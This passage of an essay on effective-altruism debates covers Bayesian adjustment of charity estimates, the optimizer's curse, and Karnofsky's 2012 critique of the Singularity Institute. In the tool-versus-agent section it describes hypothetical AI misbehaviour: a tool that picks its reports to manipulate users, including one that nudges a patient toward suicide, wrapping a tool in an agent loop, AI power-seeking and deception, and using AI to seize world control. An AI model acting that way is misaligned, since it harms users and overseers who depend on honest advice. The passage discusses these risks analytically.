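The estimate of 10^3 might describe a well-tested programme whose value is known to within about a factor of two. It ranks above the claim of 10^10, although that claim was ten million times larger. A claim of 10^20 with the same error of 3 would still rank above it, so this prior doesn't stop a big enough claim from coming out ahead. To reproduce Karnofsky's result, the error in the logarithm must also grow with the claim. With an error of 10, the true value behind a claim of 10^10 could easily be anything between 1 and 10^20, and the donor learns almost nothing from it.

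The prior also matters when comparing ordinary health charities. David Barry, a GiveWell reader, started from an estimate of $100 per life saved by treating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, and assumed that this figure came from the best 5 per cent of health charities. A typical charity would then save a life for about $260 if the middle 95 per cent of charities covered a tenfold range of cost-effectiveness, and for about $4,500 if they covered a ten-thousandfold range. Barry thought Giving What We Can assumed something like the narrower range and GiveWell something like the wider one.

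Karnofsky thought the crucial question was whether the prior probability of having an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises. If it does not, the prior has a fat tail, and the largest possible outcomes can dominate the expected value however improbable they are. Yudkowsky's mugging puzzle came from such a prior, and he later repeated that any prior based only on how complex a hypothesis is to compute would have this problem. Karnofsky was inclined to reject fat-tailed priors because their implications were so strange. But he was then choosing a prior because paying the mugger seemed absurd, and using that prior to explain why nobody should pay.

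### The exchange with Steven Kaas

MIRI funded a long reply by Steven Kaas, who posted it on LessWrong in March 2013 under the name steven0461. Kaas argued that a Bayesian adjustment could turn competent existential risk charities from good ideas into bad ones only if the prior was extreme, and that nobody had a good reason to hold such a prior. He held that a probability had to come from a model of the world, and that people should not choose one because it led to reasonable-sounding decisions.

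Kaas tried to show how extreme a prior would have to be to favor international aid over AI risk research. Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute had estimated that each dollar of AI risk research saved about eight present lives in expectation, while saving one life through international aid cost about $1,000. Even if future generations counted for nothing, aid would be the better choice only if Salamon's estimate had less than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being correct. Kaas guessed that the estimate was too high, but not by a factor of 10,000. His comparison assumed that the research either achieved what Salamon estimated or did nothing, and so ignored the possibility that it made matters worse.

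Kaas then tried a prior without a fat tail. In his example, one charity in a thousand saves at least 1,000 lives per million dollars, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. Most of those million charities are obviously not contenders, and the donor doesn't have to identify the best one with certainty. Narrowing the choice to a hundred charities gives a 1 per cent chance of saving 100,000 lives, which has the same expected value as saving 1,000 for certain. Kaas pointed out that people overcome odds much longer than a million to one when they recognize an acquaintance in a foreign country.

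He also warned against making the same adjustment twice. Someone who estimates a charity's value may already have lowered the figure because it seemed too good to be true. A donor who lowers it again for that reason will end up too pessimistic.

Karnofsky replied that he had always agreed that Bayesian adjustment does not defeat the case for existential risk charity. He thought it did defeat the case for a charity that made no strong argument for its impact and relied on the idea that any chance of success was enough. He and Kaas both thought a donor should support an existential risk charity only if it made a strong overall case. They might disagree about how strong the case had to be, and probably disagreed about whether MIRI's was strong enough.

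Karnofsky denied that his prior made any particular event nearly impossible, because the prior was about how much better one action is than another. Suppose one action has a 10^-10 chance of saving 10^30 lives and another has a 50 per cent chance of saving one. The calculation that makes the first look vastly better leaves out any effect that the person saved by the second might have on the far future. Karnofsky expected that further thought would usually turn up more such omissions, and that accounting for them would tend to bring the estimated values of the two actions closer together.

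He also accepted that good evidence can immediately overcome a tiny prior probability. If someone draws a random number between 1 and 10^100 and announces it, it is reasonable to believe them, even though that number had almost no chance of being drawn. This example supports Kaas's argument, because it means a donor cannot dismiss a charity just by pointing to a low prior. But such an announcement is usually very reliable, as is recognizing a familiar face. A long argument about machines that do not yet exist is much weaker evidence, and nobody had a good way of measuring how much weaker.

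### Calculation and judgement

Giving What We Can denied making this mistake. Ord said its members had informally adjusted their estimates since before its launch. He compared this to expecting someone who scores 150 on one IQ test to score lower on the next, because the average is 100. He thought Karnofsky had confused choosing the option with the highest expected value, which was right, with calculating that value from raw data, which was wrong. Karnofsky answered that Giving What We Can still relied heavily on raw figures and had published nothing about how large the errors in them might be. Ord said the organization quoted the raw figures because it had no others.

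Amodei thought Ord's distinction missed a more general point, that maximizing expected value could be the right goal but a bad working method, just as no one would try to explain the Second World War by simulating every particle on Earth. He also thought that writing down probabilities tempts people to forget how uncertain the numbers are. He took asteroid impacts and nuclear war seriously, but thought most of the extreme technologies people worried about were poorly understood and fairly far off. He did not expect ever to face a real choice between an existential risk charity and a poverty charity.

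A reader signing as Jonah S replied that charities might differ in value by many powers of ten, and that people relying on intuition often miss such differences. Beckstead also thought that once a donor had properly tried to gather evidence, the best available calculation should count for more than most informal reasoning.

In June 2014 Karnofsky defended his preference again, mostly without formulas, in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, which contrasts two ways of making a decision. In sequence thinking, a person builds one model, makes a best guess at each part and accepts the model's conclusion. In cluster thinking, a person looks at the decision from several perspectives and limits how much any uncertain perspective can affect the result.

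Karnofsky's example was a choice between a charity that vaccinates children and one whose research might help people settle space. A sequence thinker cuts the vaccine estimate by 50 per cent twice, for errors and for doubts about the organization, which leaves a quarter of it. The same person cuts the space estimate by 95, 75, 80 and 95 per cent, which leaves one part in 8,000, but still chooses the space charity if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the vaccine charity's. A cluster thinker counts the space calculation as one uncertain point in that charity's favour, but chooses the vaccine charity because it has a more reliable estimate, a better organization, the support of expert opinion and a better track record.

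Karnofsky thought cluster thinking led to better decisions because it limited the damage one bad guess could do. He cited Robin Hanson's argument for cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them, which depends on ten conditions. Hanson gave each a probability of 50 to 80 per cent, so the chance that all ten hold is between about 0.1 and 11 per cent. If one of those probabilities should have been 1 in 100,000, the estimate is far too high. Karnofsky also imagined a drunk person who thinks of a clever reason to jump from a height. That person should distrust the reasoning however large the promised benefit, because they would be using the same impaired judgement to decide how much to discount it.

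Cluster thinking can ignore differences that really are enormous. Karnofsky admitted that it might give an impression that one charity is better run as much weight as a claim that the other's goal matters 200 billion times more. It also has no rule for counting perspectives, so a sceptic can count expert opinion and track record separately even if the experts based their opinion on the track record, and an advocate can split one argument for AI safety into three.

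He wanted some people to keep making calculations. He believed the world needed more sequence thinking because it produced new ideas and made them easier to criticize, and he admitted that he had at first underrated some arguments about the long-term future. To persuade a cluster thinker, however, someone had to make an argument less uncertain, not just show that nobody had found a flaw in it.

### The optimizer's curse

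The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler had described part of this problem in 2006 as the optimizer's curse. When people choose the option with the highest estimate, that estimate will on average be too high, even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose ten charities would each save 10 lives with a grant, and a donor's estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 3. The highest estimate will average about 14.6 lives, because it belongs to the charity with the most favorable error. With a hundred such charities, it will average about 17.5.

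Because of the curse, the charity with the highest estimate tends to do less good than estimated, but this does not always mean the donor chose badly. If all the estimates are equally rough and the donor has the same prior for every charity, adjusting the estimates toward that prior lowers the high ones without changing their order. The adjustment can reverse the order when some estimates are much rougher than others, as when a donor compares AI safety with malaria nets. *Valuing Winners* (2026) makes a similar distinction between choosing the best option and estimating its value, and finds that the best correction depends on the decision-maker's aim.

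Researchers still often overlook the curse. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined 55 papers from the journal *Management Science* and found that all but two used an evaluation method prone to it. They showed that the method can produce estimates of large benefits that do not exist.

A Bayesian adjustment works well against the winner's curse when there is enough data to measure the prior. Meta runs many experiments on its products and launches the changes that seem to work best, so the estimated benefits tend to be too high. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, drew their priors from data and reduced this bias more than existing methods did, even when some of their assumptions were substantially wrong. Nobody can do the same for existential risk, because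 there is no record of hundreds of comparable attempts to prevent human extinction and their results.

Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) rejects the idea that precise probabilities can express all uncertainty. A donor who agrees can still lower a speculative estimate, but cannot calculate by how much. Karnofsky had already accepted this in 2011, when he wrote that he could not usefully state his own prior for charities and offered the formula mainly as a reason to distrust formal calculations.

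## Karnofsky's 2012 objections to the Singularity Institute

In May 2012, Karnofsky posted *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* on LessWrong. He examined the Institute's particular arguments and staff, because no general formula could tell donors whether it deserved their money. GiveWell had recently started GiveWell Labs, which could consider charities in any field, so he could no longer tell readers that the Institute was outside GiveWell's scope. His colleagues agreed that GiveWell should not recommend the Institute, but he took sole responsibility for the arguments, some of which he retracted in 2016. The post became the most-upvoted article ever on LessWrong, according to the Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky*.

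Muehlhauser, then the Institute's executive director, read a draft of the objections. He told Karnofsky that some were correct, especially those about the Institute's past competence, and that the Institute had never clearly explained in writing why the others were mistaken. Karnofsky counted this reply in the Institute's favour.

Karnofsky began by restating the Institute's case for Friendly AI. Within 20 to 100 years, someone might build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way. It would probably act on a utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes. Most possible utility functions would leave out nearly everything people value, so someone had to work out in advance how to write a "Friendly" one.

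Karnofsky had three main objections. He found the Institute's arguments too vague to refute, so he did not claim that his objections proved its work worthless. But he suspected that acting on those arguments would make an AI catastrophe more likely.

### The danger of a "Friendly" AI

Karnofsky imagined that the Institute had built an AGI and had a formal argument that its utility function was Friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument. He put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent if the Institute then switched the AGI on, though he admitted that he had no tight argument for this figure.

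Karnofsky quoted a LessWrong contributor, Wei Dai, who compared proving an AI safe to proving a cryptographic scheme secure. Even after decades of practice, cryptographers were still finding errors in their proofs and attacks that their definitions of security had left out. Karnofsky also thought programmers might correctly write down values that turned out to be catastrophic. Or an AI with good goals might have a faulty picture of the world, which nobody noticed until the AI had already changed a great deal. He thought complex plans usually fail when people cannot test them and learn from the results.

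Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that he had never expected a proof to guarantee safety, only to show that an AI would remain stable while it rewrote its own code. He considered disaster certain without such a proof and thought the AI might work with one, provided the programmers had proved the right thing. He asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that so many capable people would miss something, given that human values are complicated but not infinitely so. He would be "pretty relaxed" if humanity had two hundred years to solve the problem and faced no penalty for wrong guesses.

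That was a fair challenge to the 90 per cent figure, but it did not address the lack of testing. Karnofsky expected failure because a single wrong guess could be fatal.

In his own reply, published in July, Muehlhauser argued that the objection showed only that Friendly AI was hard, as the Institute had always said. He reasoned that if disaster was nearly certain when nobody tried, even a poor chance of success was an improvement, so the objection mattered only if there was a safer alternative. Karnofsky answered that there might be safer approaches the Institute had not thought of, including some that would become possible only with later tools.

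Paul Crowley, the reader who had questioned Karnofsky in 2010, opened a separate LessWrong thread for each part of the critique. In one of them, *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1* (2012), some commenters doubted another assumption in Muehlhauser's reply, that a failed attempt would be no worse than no attempt. They argued that an AI indifferent to people might kill everyone, but one that almost had human values might create a world worse than an empty one. One commenter thought the easiest way to build such an AI was to attempt a Friendly one and "get the sign of something wrong".

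### Tool AI and agent AI

Karnofsky's second objection was that the Institute had ignored a safer kind of AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, ignore it or change the settings. He called such software a tool and contrasted it with an agent. Both calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given a fixed set of data. A tool then reports that action to a person, along with its likely effects and some alternatives, while an agent carries it out.

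Karnofsky believed that programmers could separate choosing an action from carrying it out in nearly all modern software. IBM's Watson, which played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could speak an answer or simply list its top candidates with a score for each. The Institute had discussed an "oracle" AI that only answered questions, but Karnofsky thought the Institute was picturing a confined agent. A tool, in his view, would have no goal of its own, so it might misinterpret a question and recommend a bad plan, but it would have no reason to deceive anyone.

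An AGI of this kind could help people solve the problem of Friendly AI so quickly that all earlier work on it would become irrelevant. People could also use it to see what a utility function would lead to before giving that function to an agent. Karnofsky was especially bothered that the Institute had published almost nothing about the idea.

#### The exchange with Jaan Tallinn

Karnofsky had already defended the idea at length against Tallinn, one of the Institute's major donors. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) records a call between them, which Amodei also joined, and the six weeks of emails that followed. Karnofsky wrote a short program for what he called the "Google Maps AGI". It works out what the user wants, predicts the result of each possible action, scores the results and reports the best action. He asked Tallinn which step was dangerous.

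Tallinn focused on the prediction step, which had to contain most of the program's intelligence but which Karnofsky had not described in detail. Tallinn also pointed out that someone could turn the tool into an agent by adding a simple "master" program that repeatedly queried it for actions and carried them out. For example, the program might query which data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. The owners of rival systems would also be under pressure to let them run without waiting for a person.

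Karnofsky agreed that adding a master program to the tool would probably be easy, and that the tool would be "enormously dangerous" because it would help its users get whatever they wanted. He was more worried that someone would use it to seize control of the world than that it would run out of control. He thought research on Friendliness would do little to stop such a person, who would have no wish to use it. If he were greedy and had such a machine, he wrote, he would ask it for superweapons and would certainly not let it loose to rewrite itself.

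By the end, Tallinn thought that Karnofsky's position required at least a 99 per cent chance that three things would all be true:

- The first AGI would be a tool.
- It would have no harmful side effects.
- Nobody would use it to build another kind of AGI.

If the three were independent, each would have to be about 99.7 per cent likely. Tallinn gave the combination less than 10 per cent because it had "too many ANDs", and probably less than 1 per cent after considering other evidence. Karnofsky said this was close to his main intuitions, though not exactly his position. He thought it more likely that people working with narrower AI systems would make the Institute's work obsolete before anyone built an AGI.

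Tallinn set such a high standard because he put the chance of humanity dying in an AGI disaster "in double digits" and thought people should try anything that might help. A donor who expects a charity to show that its work will be useful needs much less confidence about the future to turn the Institute down.

#### Yudkowsky's reply

In his 2012 reply, Yudkowsky argued that an AI that only shows people plans sounds simple in English but is hard to specify in mathematics. No planner can examine every possible action, so it has to take shortcuts, and its plan will depend on those shortcuts as well as on the user's goal. He gave the example of the Rubik's Cube, where people took about 30 years to establish that 20 moves are always enough to solve it and had to invent new mathematics and software to do so. A tool that planned better than humanity would also have to do original research and write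 its own programs.

People might also not understand a tool AI's advice. The chess computer Deep Blue could justify a move only by pointing to billions of possible sequences. If programmers told a tool to prefer plans that people could understand, it would start choosing what to report based on how people would react. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, Viliam Bur, a patient asks a tool for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool reports that death is certain and near because it predicts that the patient will respond with suicide, which would remove the disease at no cost.

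Karnofsky's proposal differs somewhat from this example, because a fixed procedure displays the result instead of selecting a report for its effects. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky discussed that procedure in the comments, using AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for an ideal AI with unlimited computing power. Karnofsky suggested having AIXI print its plan in readable form, asking about the plan's consequences, and adjusting the program until its plans looked safe. Yudkowsky replied that a person would have nothing to read, because AIXI's plans are bare output signals and its model of the world could take any form. AIXI also pursues goals defined by its own sensory input, and nobody knew how to give it a goal about the outside world.

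Karnofsky pointed out that Google Maps does not think like a person, yet its programmers had given it a display that people understand. He asked why AGI should be different. Yudkowsky distrusted such analogies and thought ordinary software was far too simple to be a guide. He expected that keeping parts of the system understandable might account for 30 per cent of the trouble in his own plans for Friendly AI.

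He answered the charge of neglect more convincingly. Leading AI researchers had proposed many different solutions, and he could find none who considered tool AI the obvious one. Much existing software, including the programs that adjust a car's fuel mixture or trade shares within microseconds, also acts without human approval. Whichever design proved best, people would need specialists to judge whether it was safe.

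Yudkowsky's reply showed that a tool AI could be dangerous, but not that it would be as dangerous as an agent. That comparison depends on how much safety people gain by having to approve an AI's plans, and he wrote that he had not made much progress on stating this precisely.

#### Tools that became agents

Some commenters on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012) expected the distinction between tools and agents to be short-lived. They predicted that people would build agents because agents are faster and more capable, and gave self-driving cars and aircraft autopilots as examples. Karnofsky had considered a related argument, that teams racing for power would choose agents. He replied that anyone reckless enough to do so would also ignore research on Friendliness, so the world needed security measures against such people. He did not discuss ordinary companies that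 build agents because customers want them. These companies have good reason to use safety research, since customers also want agents that follow instructions.

The 2023 LessWrong post *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing systems like ChatGPT, which at first mostly produced text for a person to read. It gave more credit to the writer Gwern Branwen, who had argued that agents would be more intelligent and more valuable than tools. Developers were already rushing to turn language models into agents.

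People now widely use leading models as agents. Robert Wiblin, a podcast host, recounted in 2026 how quickly expert opinion had changed. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop", and two months later he said they were "rocking the profession".

Karnofsky was right that the two steps can be separated, since the same model can recommend a change to a program or make the change itself. "Tool" and "agent" therefore now describe ways of using a model better than they describe kinds of AI. But he had told Tallinn that people would not connect such software to the world until they were very confident it was safe, and he underestimated how much they would gain by doing so sooner. Tallinn's master program was a better forecast, since developers commonly build an agent by writing a simple program that prompts a language model for the next step, carries it out, returns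 the result to the model and repeats.

### An unlikely scenario

Karnofsky's third objection was that the Institute's scenario combined many assumptions and was much less likely than it seemed. He argued that the Institute's research would matter only if AGI arrived in a sudden jump, before less general AI had transformed the world or given people much better ways to study the problem. He had told Tallinn that the work was a bit like designing Facebook before the Internet.

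Karnofsky argued that even after a sudden jump in AI capability, the Institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals might make little sense. Programmers could judge the intelligence of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, only by how well it helped people, so they could hardly make it more intelligent without making it more helpful. He suggested that AGI might develop in the same way. He thought there was a more than 90 per cent chance that the distinction would turn out to be nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant.

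Language models have given this last suggestion some support. A commenter on the 2023 post discussed a standard example in which a machine told to fill a cauldron floods the room to make sure the cauldron is full. The commenter expected a robot running a language model to understand the request and stop once the cauldron was full, but still worried that AI systems might seek power or deceive people. And an AI can understand what someone wants without having any goal of providing it.

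Muehlhauser replied that the case for the Institute did not depend on a sudden jump in AI capability. He argued that machines would eventually do most tasks, that they would not necessarily do what people liked, and that research could improve the odds of a good outcome. The Institute was not committed to one design and wanted to assemble experts who could judge which approaches were worth pursuing as AI developed.

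This answered the charge that the Institute relied on a single scenario, but it made another of Karnofsky's criticisms more serious. He responded that donors can fairly easily hold an organization to account for a narrow task, such as developing a theory of safe utility functions, but that if its mission is to reduce AI risk by whatever means seem best, they have to trust the people who choose the means.

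Karnofsky also had more familiar doubts, which Crowley reposted in a thread called *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute critique* (2012). He thought AGI might be too far off to matter yet, might be less powerful than the Institute supposed, or might prefer bargaining with people to attacking them. He compared this last possibility to people's relationship with mosquitoes. People are far more intelligent than mosquitoes and would like to be rid of them in many places, but have not managed it. They might well prefer to make a deal if mosquitoes could keep one. Karnofsky wrote that if these had been his only objections, he would have found the Institute's case strong enough to invest in.

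### The organization

Karnofsky normally avoided judging a charity by his impression of its staff. He made an exception for the Institute because it was not repeating an approach that had worked before, so donors had little else to go on. He thought a group with such important claims should have won more impressive supporters. Its admirers mentioned the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but he had found no public statement by either endorsing its views on Friendliness. He suspected from their talks at the Singularity Summit that both disagreed with those views.

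Karnofsky saw few achievements at the Singularity Institute and little effort to get useful feedback. In 2011 he had suggested to Tallinn that people with unusual insight into AI should be able to produce something marketable along the way, such as better translation software, and that sales would test their abilities and bring in money. Tallinn compared this to demanding that the cure for a fatal disease have some other commercial use.

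Karnofsky also had the impression that the Institute's staff and supporters believed they were unusually rational. He had read most of Yudkowsky's essays on rationality and enjoyed them, but did not think they proved that Yudkowsky was rational, any more than good essays about basketball prove that someone can play. He looked for evidence in successful businesses, prestigious awards or clear innovations. He feared that overconfidence led the staff to blame other people's reasoning when their own arguments failed to persuade. The staff also seemed to him to spend more time on LessWrong posts and rationality training than on AI.

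Karnofsky was also troubled by a theft that cost the Institute $118,803 in 2009, about 22 per cent of its $541,080 budget that year. He blamed poor hiring or poor financial controls. He did have a good impression of the new leadership, and he admired the staff's sincere wish to help the world. Some readers of *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute critique* (2012), the thread on this part of the post, thought he had mostly summarized complaints already common on LessWrong. Another reader, who had often heard there that the Institute was a good place to donate, was "rather greatly persuaded" that it was not.

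Muehlhauser conceded much of this. He agreed that the Institute's arguments were often vague and that its staff, himself included, had overestimated their own rationality. He listed many recent improvements, but said they showed only that the Institute was reaching a basic level of competence. He said it lacked endorsements partly because it had not tried very hard to get them, and that it had put building a community ahead of research because a proper research team would need exceptional mathematicians and at least a few million dollars a year. This explanation gave donors no evidence that the staff could do the research once they had the money.

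Karnofsky advised donors not to give to the Institute even if they cared most about existential risk. He called reducing such risks a "relatively high-potential cause" and planned to investigate it through GiveWell Labs. In the meantime, he suggested, donors could put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account that holds donations until the donor recommends a charity, which would give the Institute a reason to improve. He rejected the argument that even a tiny chance of success was enough to justify donating, as he had in his posts on expected value, and noted that the Institute's leaders rejected it too. Muehlhauser thought it would be easier to reform the Institute than to replace it because it already had experienced staff and committed donors.

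After reading the replies, Karnofsky wrote that he and the Institute's leaders disagreed about what the Institute had to show. The leaders seemed to think it was enough to show that AI risk was overwhelmingly important and that the Institute compared well with other groups working on it. Karnofsky did not accept that existential risk should outweigh every other consideration. He also thought that Muehlhauser, in arguing for putting AI first, had explained how much good success would do but not how likely a donor was to bring it about. He wanted to compare the Institute with every charity that asked for donations, including those fighting malaria.

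## The case for proven causes over speculative ones

Some effective altruists accepted that the far future matters most but still donated to malaria nets. Peter Hurford, who later ran an AI policy institute, explained why in a 2013 essay on LessWrong. He agreed with Bostrom and Beckstead about the importance of the far future, but he thought people couldn't influence it reliably. So he planned to go back to supporting GiveWell's top charities, except when a donation would help him learn how much good a cause did.

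Hurford granted that a great many people might live in the future, but he doubted that donors could tell a project that would help those people from one that only sounded helpful.

### Common sense as a guide

Hurford thought common sense had a poor record of predicting which programmes work. He gave examples of plausible-sounding arguments that relied on it: cultural exchanges between the United States and China should create goodwill and so make nuclear war less likely, papers from MIRI should help make a superintelligent machine benevolent, and better education should help people deal with whatever dangers arise.

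His evidence included a quiz by Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, who described eight social programmes and asked readers to guess which had succeeded. Few people did well. One programme, Even Start, taught literacy to parents and children together and had no effect, although such teaching seems bound to help. A commenter asked whether Todd had chosen the programmes because their results were surprising, in which case the quiz would show that common sense can fail but not how often.

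### Deworming and VillageReach

Hurford also argued that impressive estimates tend not to hold up when someone checks them. His best example was the figure of $3.41 per year of healthy life for deworming, which MacAskill had relied on in his debate with GiveWell. It came from a chapter with 18 authors in a major report on health priorities. GiveWell wrote in *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* (2011) that it corresponded with six scholars over several months before obtaining the spreadsheet behind the figure.

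Nearly all the benefit came from curing one symptom, a cognitive impairment caused by roundworm. The spreadsheet implied that 22 per cent of Latin American children aged 5 to 14 had this impairment, that it was almost as bad as blindness, and that a single dose of medicine cured it for a year. That would mean those children were losing 11.2 million years of healthy life annually, compared with an official total of 31,000 for roundworm in the same group.

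GiveWell found five errors. Three of them greatly exaggerated the harm from this symptom:

| Error | Exaggeration |
|---|---|
| Counting every child at risk as a child with the impairment | 20 times |
| Applying a figure for a million children to about 209,000 | about 5 times |
| Using the severity score of a different symptom | about 19 times |

Correcting all five errors raised the cost to $326.43. Hurford stopped at that figure, but GiveWell thought it was too high, partly because the calculation left out long-term effects. Including them lowered the cost to $138.28, and GiveWell's best estimate was between $30 and $80, or roughly 9 to 23 times the original figure. GiveWell continued to regard deworming as highly promising and made another grant for it, of $1.4 million, in April 2025.

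The episode supports Hurford's distrust of rough estimates, since a guess about AI could easily be less accurate than an estimate by leading experts on worms. But deworming remained a good cause after the correction. GiveWell could find the mistakes because it had disease statistics to check the spreadsheet against, and nobody has comparable statistics for AI catastrophes.

VillageReach, a charity that improved the supply of vaccines to clinics in Mozambique, had been GiveWell's top recommendation. Vaccination rates in Cabo Delgado province rose sharply during its pilot project, and GiveWell estimated that the charity saved lives for under $1,000 each. In December 2011, GiveWell (2011) warned that VillageReach might not repeat this success on a larger scale. The following year, GiveWell began to doubt the original success too.

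According to GiveWell's *Rethinking VillageReach's pilot project*, vaccination had also risen a great deal in the neighbouring province of Niassa. Foreign donors had started paying into general funds for Mozambique's health ministry, and both provinces might have spent some of that money on vaccines, but GiveWell could not find out whether they had. Surveys taken after VillageReach left Cabo Delgado disagreed about whether coverage had fallen. GiveWell no longer had strong confidence that VillageReach had caused the increase, although donors had given it more than $2 million on GiveWell's recommendation. GiveWell (2012) acknowledged that it would have noticed the weaknesses in one of the charts that had persuaded it sooner if it had routinely asked for raw data.

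Hurford asked why speculative causes, with even rougher estimates, should hold up better under the same scrutiny. But a donor who supported VillageReach in 2010 had good reason to think it was a proven cause, so the case also suggests that "proven" describes how thoroughly a cause has been checked so far.

Advocates of speculative causes often replied that their estimates could be a thousand times too high and the causes would still be worth funding. Hurford answered with an example about the mortgage investments behind the financial crisis, taken from Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise*. In the example, an investor loses money only if five mortgages all default, and each has a 5 per cent chance of defaulting. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is 0.05^5, or 1 in 3.2 million. If the mortgages always default together, it is 1 in 20, which is 160,000 times higher.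 One wrong assumption can therefore make an estimate wrong by much more than a factor of a thousand.

### Experts, biases and a lottery

Hurford did not think experts could make up for the lack of evidence. The psychologist James Shanteau had found that experts judge well when they study stable things and get feedback, but badly when they predict changing human behaviour without feedback. Forecasts about existential risk fall into the second group. One commenter agreed that expert predictions of when advanced AI would arrive were nearly worthless, but thought claims about how such systems would behave were more solid because they depended on arguments that anyone could examine. He compared this to the iPhone, which obeyed the laws of economics even though nobody had predicted when it would appear.

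Hurford also listed biases that might make people too favourable to existential risk work. People tend to be optimistic, to overestimate their control over events, and to underestimate how quickly small doubts add up. He thought the work also had a "wow factor", because saving the world is more exciting than handing out bed nets and had higher status among effective altruists and LessWrong readers. A commenter from the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group in Oxford, admitted that this had "certainly" drawn him to his job.

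Hurford acknowledged that other biases worked against speculative causes, but he expected the biases in their favour to be worse, because speculative causes offer no feedback to correct them. However, the same lack of feedback would leave the biases against speculative causes uncorrected.

Hurford's last argument compared speculative causes to a lottery with unstated odds, in which a $2 ticket might win $100. He would not want to play, even if he knew that the chance of winning was somewhere between 1 in 150 and 1 in 10.

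The arithmetic supports Hurford less than it seems to. The ticket is worth its price if the chance of winning is better than 1 in 50. Someone who considers every probability in Hurford's range equally likely should use the average, about 5.3 per cent, which makes the ticket worth $5.33. Refusing it shows ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds, which Hurford himself had listed as a bias against speculative causes. One commenter added that people should distrust lotteries because the organizer sets the rules to make money. Another thought that buying shares in an unusual start-up was a better comparison. With AI, however, a donor has no reliable range of probabilities, and the work might do harm.

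### Paying to learn

Hurford made an exception for donations that buy knowledge. Suppose a donor can fund a proven programme that does 1 unit of good, or a speculative one that has a 5 per cent chance of doing 10 units and otherwise does nothing. The speculative programme has an expected value of only 0.5 units, so the donor should choose the proven one. But suppose a study costing a tenth of the budget would reveal whether the speculative programme works. The donor could then fund whichever programme was better, for an expected 0.9 × (0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 1.3 units, which is more than the 1 unit from funding the proven programme without the study.

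Hurford thought such opportunities were rare in practice. Many promising organizations did not measure their work well enough for a donor to learn from it, and others already had all the money they needed. Most donors also lacked the time and knowledge to judge what they would learn. He thought GiveWell's top charities offered useful practice for harder questions, such as how reducing disease affects the rest of society.

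VillageReach's case supports his caution. In 2012 GiveWell was seriously considering recommending it again, because it shared its failures openly and others could learn from them. A commenter on the post reported in December 2013 that GiveWell had never renewed its recommendation.

Learning whether MIRI was useful would have taken even longer. When a commenter asked how anyone would know if MIRI were useless, another suggested giving it $150 million for basic research and waiting 15 to 20 years. He also mentioned cheaper signs, such as outside experts coming to see its research as irrelevant. A third reader worried that Hurford's rule would have ruled out funding GiveWell in its early days. Hurford left some room for this, since he thought committed effective altruists might make small investments in new organizations and press them to measure their results.

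### Kaufman and Singer

Jeff Kaufman took a similar position in *Why Global Poverty?*, a talk at the EA Global conference in August 2015. He compared what different countries pay for health. Britain would spend up to about $50,000 for a year of healthy life, while GiveWell estimated that a year gained through deworming cost about $75.

Kaufman described existential risks as lying on a range from dangers such as asteroids, which scientists understood well and governments already paid to track, to AI, which few people worked on. He accepted that this neglect was a reason to look at AI, but asked how anyone would know they were making progress. Researchers could prove the theorems they thought a safe AI needed and win the respect of mathematicians, and their work would seem to be going well even if they had chosen the wrong theorems. He thought there might be a risk between the two extremes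 that donors could usefully reduce, but did not know of one. He split his own efforts equally between building the movement and helping people directly, and thought poverty was the best cause for the direct work.

Peter Singer, whose drowning child argument had influenced Ord, also wrote mainly about poverty and animals in his 2015 book *The Most Good You Can Do*, but its last chapter is about preventing human extinction.

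A LessWrong post from February 2016, *On ‘Why Global Poverty?’ and Arguments from Unobservable Impacts*, answered Kaufman with a story about a driver on a remote road who sees a man with a flat tyre and, further on, someone lying motionless. The driver can change a tyre and has no medical training, but should still go to the person on the ground. The story leaves out part of Kaufman's problem, because the driver can walk over and find out whether the person needs help. The post was stronger in its practical conclusion that, if nobody knew how to judge work on existential risk, donors should pay someone to work that out.

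Kaufman later came to hold much the same view. In *Revisiting "Why Global Poverty"* (2022), he called part of his treatment of existential risk "mostly wrong". He had missed that research into what would reduce these risks was itself a strong candidate for funding. He had also become less confident that governments were dealing with the well-known dangers. His complaint about feedback had been aimed mainly at MIRI, and he liked the more experimental AI safety research that appeared about a year after his talk.

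### Unproven research that succeeded

Every proven programme was once unproven. One reader pointed out to Hurford that the smallpox vaccine, the first vaccine, had by one count saved more than half a billion lives. The reader asked whether an effective altruist would have told Edward Jenner to work on something else.

Hurford replied that he regretted the word "unproven". He had meant to favour causes that people approach experimentally and that give quick feedback. Jenner's vaccine meets both criteria, since Jenner could expose a vaccinated person to smallpox and see what happened. The example also comes from a list of successful research, and Hurford had warned that people seldom hear about failed attempts.

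A researcher at MIRI gave a fuller reply on the Effective Altruism Forum. He objected to calling AI safety speculative when other people were spending billions of dollars a year on making AI more capable. He compared AI safety work to studying how to contain nuclear reactions in 1942, while physicists were building the bomb. He also thought Hurford had chosen the wrong comparison, because people often fail when they try to change society but have a good record of giving new fields a mathematical foundation, as Claude Shannon did for information theory. If one team was unlikely to succeed, he argued, donors should fund several.

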